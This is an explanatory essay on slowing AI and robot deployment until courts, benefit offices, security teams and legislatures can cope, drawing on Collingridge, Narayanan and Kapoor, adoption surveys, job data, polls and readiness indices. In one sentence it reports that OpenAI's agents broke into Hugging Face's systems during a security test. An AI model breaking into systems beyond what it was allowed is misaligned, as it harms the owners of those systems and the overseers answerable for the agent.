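# Slowing AI and Robot Deployment When Society Is Not Ready

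## What it means to slow deployment because society is not ready

A company may hold back a working AI system or robot because job centres, courts, emergency services, computer-security teams and legislatures could not keep up with the consequences. Scholars of technology policy have discussed this kind of restraint for decades. It returned to public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and the heads of rival companies said they agreed.

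That argument often confuses development with deployment. Development means training and improving a model or robot before outsiders use it, and deployment means putting it to use, anywhere from access for a few customers to general sale. Either can slow while the other continues. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT as they do today and businesses would keep finding new uses for it. An Observer opinion piece, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), recommends continuing research and investment but testing each new model before general release, much as new drugs are tested. If only development stopped, a job centre would still face all the disruption that existing products can cause, whereas a halt to deployment would spare it anything new for the time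 being but might lead to a bigger change later.

Readiness is the ability of named institutions to absorb a given deployment without failing at their normal work. It has to be judged for a particular institution and a particular deployment. A city's courts, for example, might cope easily with the disputes that five hundred delivery robots cause but be overwhelmed by those from fifty thousand. Institutional capacity is how much an institution can handle in a given time and how fast it can increase that amount. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a related idea, resilience, as a society's capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, weighing possible adaptations, carrying some out and measuring whether they worked. The same paper argues that restrictions on AI capabilities become less feasible as smaller and smaller organisations learn to train advanced systems. This suggests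 that the first developer's delay protects people only until others can build the same thing.

### Two reasons for delay

A warehouse robot whose arm sometimes strikes people nearby is an unsafe product. Its maker can find the fault, repair it and test the repair, and the delay in deployment ends when the robot passes the test.

Suppose a robot never hurts anyone and packs boxes more cheaply than people do. The robot needs no repair, but if warehouses buy it faster than the packers can find other work, the problem lies in the local labour market, the retraining schemes and the benefit offices, and it won't show up in laboratory tests of the robot. The delay ends when those institutions have caught up, which the maker is poorly placed to judge.

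Some invented figures show how the second kind of delay works. Suppose the robot will displace 15,000 packers in a region at 1,500 a month, and the region can place 1,000 people in new jobs in the first month and 50 more in each month after that. After ten months the rollout is complete and 2,750 people are still waiting for work. If the maker limits its sales so that displacement never exceeds what the region can place, the rollout takes twelve months and no queue forms. That is a cheap delay. But if the region stays at 1,000 placements a month, the same policy takes fifteen months. The length of the delay depends on how fast the institution can grow as well as on its size at the start. (Real labour markets are messier, of course: a vacancy for a nurse is no use to most packers.)

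The objection about livelihoods is old. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) opens with a foreword in which the philosopher Peter French retells the story of the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in November 1811. The machines worked as their owners wanted, letting unskilled operators produce six times as much as the artisans, at lower prices. The Luddites destroyed about 1,100 machines in about three months, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the authorities hanged at least 24 of them. In their pamphlets, the Luddites said they had no quarrel with machinery as such and objected to machinery "hurtful to commonality". They also complained that the new goods were shoddy, so the two reasons for delay were mixed even in this case.

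Amodei's case for slowing down rests mainly on AI systems that misbehave, which is a problem with the product rather than with society's readiness, though he adds that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate. The Observer piece calls for tests of safety, security and reliability, but a model could pass all of them and still put call centre staff out of work. For some products, the distinction is less clear. An AI model that finds software flaws when its user asks is working properly, but the harm from releasing it depends partly on how quickly security teams elsewhere can repair those flaws.

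Readiness also depends on how buyers use AI. An employer can use it to replace staff or can redesign the work around them. The Mint opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* argues that replacement brings in revenue sooner, while redesign takes longer and preserves jobs. If so, a region could be ready for a product when employers redesign work around their staff, but not when they use the same product to replace them.

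### Four ways to slow a rollout

A developer can withhold the product altogether. It can release the product in stages, starting with one city, a smaller version, or fewer functions, and check the results before each further step. It can restrict who may buy the product, for example by selling to hospitals but not to households. Or it can let anyone order but limit how many units it ships each month.

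Which of these helps depends on what the institutions lack. A cap suits the packers, because their difficulty is speed. It doesn't help when a single copy of a dangerous capability could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Restricted access fits that case better and can give defenders a head start, though a few hand-picked users reveal little about how the general public will behave. Staging makes most sense when nobody is sure what the effects will be. OpenAI used it in 2019 when it first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Withholding a product avoids burdening anyone but also prevents people from gaining experience with it.

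Factories have to build robots one at a time, which already limits how quickly robots can spread. A developer can offer a software model to millions of people on the day it is finished, so any limit on its spread has to be deliberate.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Releasing a product and fixing problems as they appear can fail because, by the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives Collingridge's own example. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the design and use of the car, but nobody could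 have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but altering the car means altering the many other things that have developed around it. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to resolve the dilemma. He advised favouring "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) find that writers on responsible innovation have taken up the dilemma and the advice about corrigible decisions but neglected other parts of his work, including his signs that a technology will be inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By those signs, a city that leases a hundred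 delivery robots has made a corrigible decision, but a port that rebuilds its quays around driverless cranes has not. Collingridge also thought that competition makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they all expect to win and stop looking at alternatives.

Croy raises a good objection to the advice to stay flexible. Flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars, since nobody knew there would be any. Without some ability to predict, the advice gives no guidance in a particular case, and when a problem is urgent it may be reasonable to accept a less flexible solution. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. So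 he asks only that some of the options under development be easy to correct, and that developers rely more on prediction as they gain experience. This seems right for warehouse robots, which follow a long history of mechanisation, but less helpful for AI systems with abilities that no earlier machine had.

A version of the dilemma now appears in official discussion of AI. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. Policymakers who wait for evidence leave society exposed to those risks, but if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge worried mostly about technologies becoming hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that rules can too.

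The "pacing problem" is a narrower idea. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. In his chapter of the 2011 book he edited with Allenby and Herkert, he argues that science and technology have sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to respond. Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers write statutes as if conditions will not change. The US Congress once tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically. Once the agency changed the standard, it made no sense to enforce the old requirements unaltered.

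Marchant's proposed remedies include faster rule-making, specialist courts, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and rules that state principles instead of detailed requirements. These remedies all change the law without slowing the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article, disputes the premise that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and warns that haste may sacrifice the durability and generality that make law valuable.

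Delay affects the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma differently. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. Delaying deployment gives slow lawmakers more time, but it does little about their ignorance unless somebody is learning in the meantime.

### Release early, or wait

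Two opposite conclusions follow from the worry that institutions are slow, depending on how one thinks they learn.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the clearest case for releasing early. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that planning without experience is very difficult, because most expert predictions in the field have been wrong so far. On this view, society has to learn by using real systems, and should start with weak ones, while the stakes are low. A series of gradually stronger releases gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, whereas everybody would have to get a sudden transition right at the first attempt. This is close to Collingridge's advice about corrigible steps, but early release is also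 what a company with products to sell would want anyway.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of release, such as malicious use, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It gave no measure for telling when that had happened. It also said that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical work of making AI safe did not require it. Its later statements favour delay more strongly. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it wants the world to be able to slow frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, so that "societal resilience" can keep pace. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it concedes that if society cannot adapt to very fast progress in the normal way, typical regulation will probably not achieve much either. This weakens its 2023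 argument, which relied on gradual release to give regulators a chance to act.

Early release prepares an institution only if several conditions hold. The first harms must be small, and someone with the power to act must notice them. Lessons from the weaker product must apply to the stronger one. The institution must also finish responding before the next release. If a legislature needs three years to amend its unemployment insurance and a new model comes out every few months, it will always be legislating for a product that people have stopped using. Finally, the developer must be able to reverse a release. This last condition looks doubtful. In a paper on preparing the workforce for AI, OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after launch. The models' abilities may have grown in steps, but their use spread quickly, and a product with that many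 users is already hard to withdraw.

The case for waiting depends instead on institutions being able to learn from forecasts, rehearsals, small trials or another city's experience, without living through deployment themselves. It also depends on their using the time. Amodei thinks early proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra months, and he believes safety researchers now have an answer. A labour ministry or a court also needs to know what it would do with the time. Some legislatures act only after something has gone wrong, so a delay in which nothing goes wrong will not prompt them. If development continues while deployment waits, as the Observer piece proposes, the gap between what laboratories have and what the public has seen widens, and the eventual release is a larger shock than the one the delay avoided.

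Neither account of learning is right for every institution. An ambulance service can rehearse a surge in calls, but there is no way to rehearse the loss of a trade in a labour market, so some real exposure is probably unavoidable there, and it is more useful to ask how much to allow at once. Where a single user could do great damage with a single copy, learning from experience is too dangerous. For many products in between, staged release looks like the most defensible method, provided that the developer would stop at a bad result and the institution can respond between stages.

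A developer considering a delay first has to identify which institution would fail and which deployment would overwhelm it, and check that the institution really is behind. It then has to measure readiness, either by scoring a whole country or by testing whether one institution could handle a specified load. With that measurement, it can weigh the harm of delay, which falls partly on people who go without a useful product, against the harm of deploying too soon. After that, it has to choose how to slow down, and a method that works for AI models may not suit robots and driverless vehicles. Finally, it has to decide whether to slow down alone, and risk losing customers to a rival that does not, or to seek an agreement with competitors and governments.

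## The case that institutions lag behind automation, and the case against

"Society is not ready" is too vague to be true or false. To check it, one has to name an institution, the load a deployment would put on it, and a date by which the load would exceed what it can handle. For example, one could predict that by next summer, AI tools will report more flaws in a particular software library each week than its maintainers can fix. A year from now, somebody could check that prediction by counting the reports and the fixes.

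AI and robots place demands on institutions in at least five ways. The response times below are rough estimates and vary considerably between countries.

| Channel | Who carries the load | Usual speed of response | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and incomes | Benefit offices, retraining schemes, colleges | Weeks to pay a familiar kind of claim; a year or more to set up new courses or benefits | People stay out of work for longer and longer while vacancies stay open |
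| Computer security | Company security teams, maintainers of widely used software | Days to write an urgent repair; weeks or months until most users install it | The list of known but unrepaired flaws keeps growing, and attackers use them |
| Physical safety and public services | Emergency services, hospitals, safety regulators | Minutes to answer a call; months or years to train more crews or inspectors | Ambulances arrive later for everybody, including people who never use the product |
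| Law and liability | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Months or years for a lawsuit; often several years for a statute | Injured people cannot find out who has to pay them |
| Public consent | Elections, and regulators who answer to elected politicians | Two years between US congressional elections | People who cannot influence what they object to block whatever they can reach |

Most of these institutions respond quickly to a single case but slowly to a lasting rise in the number of cases. If a deployment keeps growing, the slow response matters more, because the institution soon uses up its spare capacity. A benefit office is failing in this sense if its queue gets longer every month, but not if it has one bad week.

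An institution also cannot respond to an incident until it hears about it, so late reporting delays even a legislature that works fast. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents, and that the European duty to report them also has important limits. It illustrates the risk that companies report too little with two more incidents from 2026, one at the software service RubyGems and one at an Australian government health portal.

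### Amodei's argument that policy is too slow

Amodei makes the broadest version of the lag argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend continues for another year or two, he expects systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so a bill drafted when AI seems limited may not become law until AI is far more capable.

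Amodei does not think legislators should simply have started sooner, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have covered the wrong things. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, showed how much frontier models can threaten computer security. He worries that policymakers are "at least a year out of step" with the technology, though he does not explain how he arrived at a year.

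He would let the government block the release of a frontier model, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. For job losses, he instead proposes wage insurance, which makes up the difference when somebody has to take a lower-paid job, along with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and, if the losses last, long-term income support. So even a developer who argues this strongly that institutions lag behind automation would not let the government block a model because the labour market was unready for it.

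Amodei makes the opposite complaint about medicines, where an unready regulator hurts patients by keeping good drugs from them. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to send many more candidates into it. He says they will overwhelm the system without reform. He wants regulators to move faster and to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some existing tests.

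Amodei compares the speed of AI capabilities with the speed of lawmaking, but institutions have to keep up with the use of AI, which can grow more slowly than its capabilities. A model's success in a laboratory does not by itself lead anyone to claim benefits. Someone first has to build a product from the model, and an employer has to buy it and reorganise work around it. If that takes thirty years, Congress has time to respond, even if it needs several years to pass a law.

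### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does take about that long. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing AI methods from building products, and both from diffusion, in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and most benefits and harms arrive only with use. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect the effects to be large but to take decades.

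Safety concerns limit how fast some AI is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on the judgement its predictions were supposed to come before. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives everyone else time to prepare, although that is not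 why hospitals delay.

Habit and organisation also limit how fast automation spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They compare AI to electric power, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also laid out whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

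The two conclude that because harm comes with deployment, people have many chances to intervene and need not worry as much about how fast capabilities develop. They restate this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the drawbacks of extraordinary government powers over new technology, proposes ways to build resilience without them, and discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their case, since slow adoption helps only if governments use the extra time to prepare.

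Some of the speed limits they describe are themselves institutions. Medical AI spreads slowly in part because the US Food and Drug Administration supervises it. If regulators relaxed their rules to keep up, as Amodei wants them to for new drugs, adoption in the fields they regulate would speed up too.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Even if the whole three points were growth, at that rate half of American firms would be using AI only in about 2031. (Technologies rarely spread in a straight line, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

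Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Just before the change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question to estimate employment-weighted adoption at 11%, and described demand as surprisingly flimsy. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), used the new question for November 2025 to January 2026 and found employment-weighted adoption of 32%. Usage can't have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording. Adoption had also been growing under the old question, by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

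Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. As @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports, 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and 28% of them never used it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. Even among these owners, who are hardly typical, only 18% of those who used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely across the surveys, but most firms that use it do so lightly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

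Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI, which may be the most useful finding for a labour ministry. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares expected use with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over a fifth expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Officials therefore get about half a year's notice of how many firms will be using AI, though the survey doesn't show whether those firms will cut staff. Half a year is long enough to hire temporary workers for a benefit office, but rarely long enough to pass a law.

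Executives were still describing slow progress in November 2026. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, reports that one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. An adviser told her that individual workers report gains that don't show up in company results. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, found revenue per worker and profit margins flat across the S&P 500 outside seven big technology firms. In its filing to go public, Anthropic listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth. Some of Peck's sources are consultants who earn money by helping companies adopt AI, so they have reason to call the job difficult. But Anthropic has reason to want adoption to look easy, which makes its admission more convincing. Peck also notes an exception in software engineering, where AI has plainly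 changed how people work.

### What has happened to jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence that AI had caused widespread job displacement, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered millions of US workers up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

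The 19% measures a gap between two groups, not a fall in either one. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have shrunk by about 11%.

Economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version appeared. Higher rates should also discourage firms from employing experienced people in the same occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little sign of that, though a firm short of money may well stop hiring juniors first. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings support the pattern but raise doubt about the cause, since ChatGPT only appeared in November of that year. Brookings' *Research on AI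 and the labor market* explains that several of the best-known studies correlate an occupation's exposure to AI with its employment trend. Anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time would produce much the same correlation.

Surveys of employers show almost no effect on employment. More than 90% of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* said AI had not affected their employment between 2023 and 2025. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in staff because of it, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. These answers are compatible with the payroll data. If young people in exposed occupations make up two in every hundred employees, a 19% shortfall among them comes to roughly four jobs in every thousand. Most employers would not notice a gap that small, and it would barely show in national figures. Executives may also not count a graduate they never hired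 as a job lost to AI.

So the burden has fallen on a small group so far, and perhaps not on unemployment insurance, the institution most people would watch. In the US, it generally pays people who have earned wages and then lost a job. A graduate who never gets a first job may not qualify, so claims could stay low while the problem grew. The problem would show up sooner in colleges and employers' training schemes. Over the longer term, there would be a shortage of experienced staff, because fewer people would have started as juniors.

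The executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the three years to 2028, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. In a separate survey, about 3,000 American employees expected a rise of 0.5%. If the small loss that executives expect were spread evenly, ordinary job turnover could hide it. It would be much harder on a town where most of the lost jobs were in one call centre.

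The evidence on jobs so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor over anyone who expected a sudden shock. It is weaker evidence about the next five years, partly because proof lags behind AI capabilities, a problem the second *International AI Safety Report* describes as the "evidence dilemma".

### When slow adoption in the past is a poor guide

The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual "at first", but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from this to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to their logic, but it gives no reason to expect adoption to accelerate. There are at least four possible reasons.

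Electrification was slow because owners had to rebuild factories around it. An AI system that could use the same screens, forms and email as an office worker would need much less rebuilding, because an employer could give it an existing job unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such systems are not yet reliable enough to work alone, and that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Their reply would weaken as the technology became more reliable. Software engineering, where AI has already changed daily work, may be an early example, since much of that work is text that a machine can test.

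New firms can also spread a technology without old firms changing. Amodei writes that teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Resistance to change inside a large insurer would stop protecting its clerks' jobs if such firms began taking its customers.

Some of the delay is a backlog of projects that firms have put on hold. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies which fear liability further down the chain are "just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, worry about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. A court ruling or statute that settled who pays could release many of those projects at once, and this legal progress would then put sudden strain on jobs. Boards are also adding pressure. One recruiter told Peck that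 some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their senior executives because those executives cannot make the change to AI.

Computer security is the clearest case, because the obstacles that slow adoption by firms don't slow attackers. A criminal who uses AI to find security flaws doesn't have to redesign a factory, consult a works council or worry about liability. A hospital that has never bought an AI product still has to repair its systems when attackers start using one. Adoption surveys miss this because they cover only law-abiding firms' own use of AI. On security, Amodei is roughly right to compare capability with response time, and it is little reassurance that four in five firms don't use AI.

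A gap opening among experienced workers as well as young ones would show that the labour market was heading the same way. So would firms adopting AI faster than they had predicted six months earlier, which would mean that officials were getting less notice than they do now.

### The pace the public wants

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about the speed of AI, and majorities have said it is too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of US adults in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

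The polls differ more about who holds this view. In a survey from late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. President Trump's opposition to slowing down may have changed his supporters' views, but the two polls can't establish that because the pollsters asked different questions of different people.

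Some poll questions include a reason to hurry. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach that would manage potential risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A country acting alone would find it hard to do both.

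These polls are good evidence that people are uneasy, but they offer little guidance on what to do. Their questions refer to "development" or how fast AI is "advancing", so a respondent who says "too fast" could be thinking of laboratory research, chatbots in schools or warehouse robots. The questions on pace also don't cover what people would give up for a slower one. Both reasons for delay do matter to the public. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting the workforce.

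Consent also depends on whether people expect anyone to act on their views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even among people who foresee a very positive effect from AI, 43% think the government has regulated it too little. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trust neither party on AI. Data centres have become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections, and Amodei thinks hostility to them is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. If he is right, the political means of giving or refusing consent are already under some strain, because a council that refuses permission for a data centre does not help a graduate who cannot find a first job.

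## Rating a country's readiness with an index

A company that sells in fifty countries can't visit every court and benefit office in them, so it may look up a published score instead. A readiness index combines many indicators, such as internet access, schooling and the quality of government, into one score for a whole country. Governments pay attention to these scores. Levy Yeyati (2025) points out in *Are we ready for AI?* that Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI.

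### How compilers turn indicators into a score

People who compile an index have to choose its indicators, put them on a common scale, decide how much each should count, and combine them. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is a convenient example because its method is simple and public. It uses about 30 indicators, including mobile phone subscriptions, the number of female science graduates, tariffs, and the share of people with social protection.

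These come in different units, so the IMF rescales each one with the formula

(x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

where x is a country's own value, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values in any country. The lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose the lowest has 20 secure internet servers per million people, the highest has 100, and a third country has 50. The third country scores 30/80, or about 0.38. If the leader then expands to 180 servers, the third country's score falls to 30/160, or about 0.19, although it hasn't lost a single server. A score of this kind shows where a country stands relative to others. A country with 0.77 does not have 77% of what it needs.

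The IMF sorts its indicators into four parts, takes a simple average within each part, and then averages the four parts. This doesn't give every indicator the same weight, because the parts contain different numbers of indicators. Digital infrastructure has ten and human capital has eleven. If every indicator counts equally within its part, the number of fixed telephone lines makes up 2.5% of the index and the share of people with social protection about 2.3%. Probably nobody would deliberately choose those weights to judge whether a country could cope with job losses.

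The IMF also tried principal component analysis, a statistical method that picks the weights to capture as much of the variation between countries as possible, and got equivalent results. This is some reassurance about the weights, but both methods add the four parts together, so a country can make up for weakness in one part with strength in another.

Whether to allow that is the most important choice in the whole procedure. Take two invented countries:

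| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the four parts | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Lowest part | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four, which puts A ahead. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. For A, this gives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4), or about 0.68, which puts B ahead. A low score reduces the geometric mean more, so A falls behind B once its weakest score drops below about 0.33. With the arithmetic mean, A would keep its lead until that score fell to 0.1.

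Neither mean is correct for every purpose. Adding the four parts would make sense if they were sources of money for retraining, because a country could replace one with another. But if A's 0.3 is its score for emergency services, good broadband can't make up for it, and even the geometric mean is too high. In that case, the lowest score may be the only one that matters.

*Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) builds a new index for 144 countries, partly from the IMF's data, and tests 27 rules for combining the numbers. It concludes that such tests show how much the choice of rule matters but cannot reveal a true set of weights, because the choice is a value judgement. It advises compilers never to publish the rank alone, and to include the separate parts and the range of results with the main score.

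### Three indices and a country report

Three indices cover AI or automation directly. The IMF's is the simplest. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, and Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote its 2025 edition. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *The Automation Readiness Index* (2018) is the only one of the three that deals with robots. ABB, which makes industrial robots, commissioned it.

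| | IMF | Oxford Insights | Economist Intelligence Unit and ABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 174 economies, 2023 | 195 countries, 2025 | 25 countries, 2018 |
| Parts | Digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics | Policy capacity; governance; AI infrastructure; public sector adoption; development and diffusion; resilience | Innovation environment; education policies; labour market policies |
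| Indicators | About 30 | 69 | 52 |
| What "ready" means | The economy can adopt AI smoothly | The government can harness AI to benefit the public | Government policy is ready for a coming wave of automation |
| Highest scores or ranks | Singapore 0.80, Denmark 0.78, United States 0.77 | United States, France, United Kingdom | South Korea, Germany, Singapore |

Several indicators in the IMF's index record people's opinions, for example about how well graduates are prepared for work. The IMF therefore advises that the scores should help readers find areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes". Journalists still rank the countries, as NDTV did when it reported that India, with 0.49, came 72nd out of 174.

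The IMF's scores are also old. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) had to use figures for 2023 to compare the United States (0.77), France (0.70) and China (0.64). Some scores rest on patchy data as well. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because it had less than a quarter of the necessary variables for at least one of the four parts, but a country just above that threshold keeps its score.

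Earlier editions of the Oxford Insights index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues now include the government's wider part in spreading AI and managing its effects. *Data Critique*, a review of the index hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the 2024 edition as having 40 indicators in three equally weighted parts, compared with 69 indicators in six parts a year later. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions. Some of that rise may be real progress, but nobody can tell how much, because Oxford Insights changed the measure in the same year. Iida and colleagues believe the index still ranks China too low, because outsiders have trouble finding out what the country is doing.

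The six parts of the new edition don't seem to count equally. A plain average of the published part scores would put Denmark fifth and China 12th, but Denmark ranks 11th and China 8th. Denmark has the highest score for resilience, while China is second to the United States in both AI infrastructure and development and diffusion. The ranks would make sense if those two parts carried more weight than resilience. Those would be the wrong weights for a company that wants to know whether a society could cope with its product.

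Oxford Insights also corrected this edition a few weeks after publishing it. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) gave the original ranks, with the Philippines 49th and South Korea eighth. In the corrected version they are 43rd and fifth. Anyone who had used a gap of a few places to choose where to launch a product would have relied on incorrect ranks.

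The automation index rates government policy, even in its scores for technology adoption. According to Process Online's *ABB and The Economist launch Automation Readiness Index*, Australia came tenth overall with 70.4, but first for technology adoption with 95.7, because it takes part in intergovernmental schemes such as the Australia-India Strategic Research Fund. A research fund may well help companies to adopt robots eventually, but a country can join one without using any more robots. None of the index's three parts is about emergency services or insurers, which would have to deal with the accidents if robots did arrive in large numbers.

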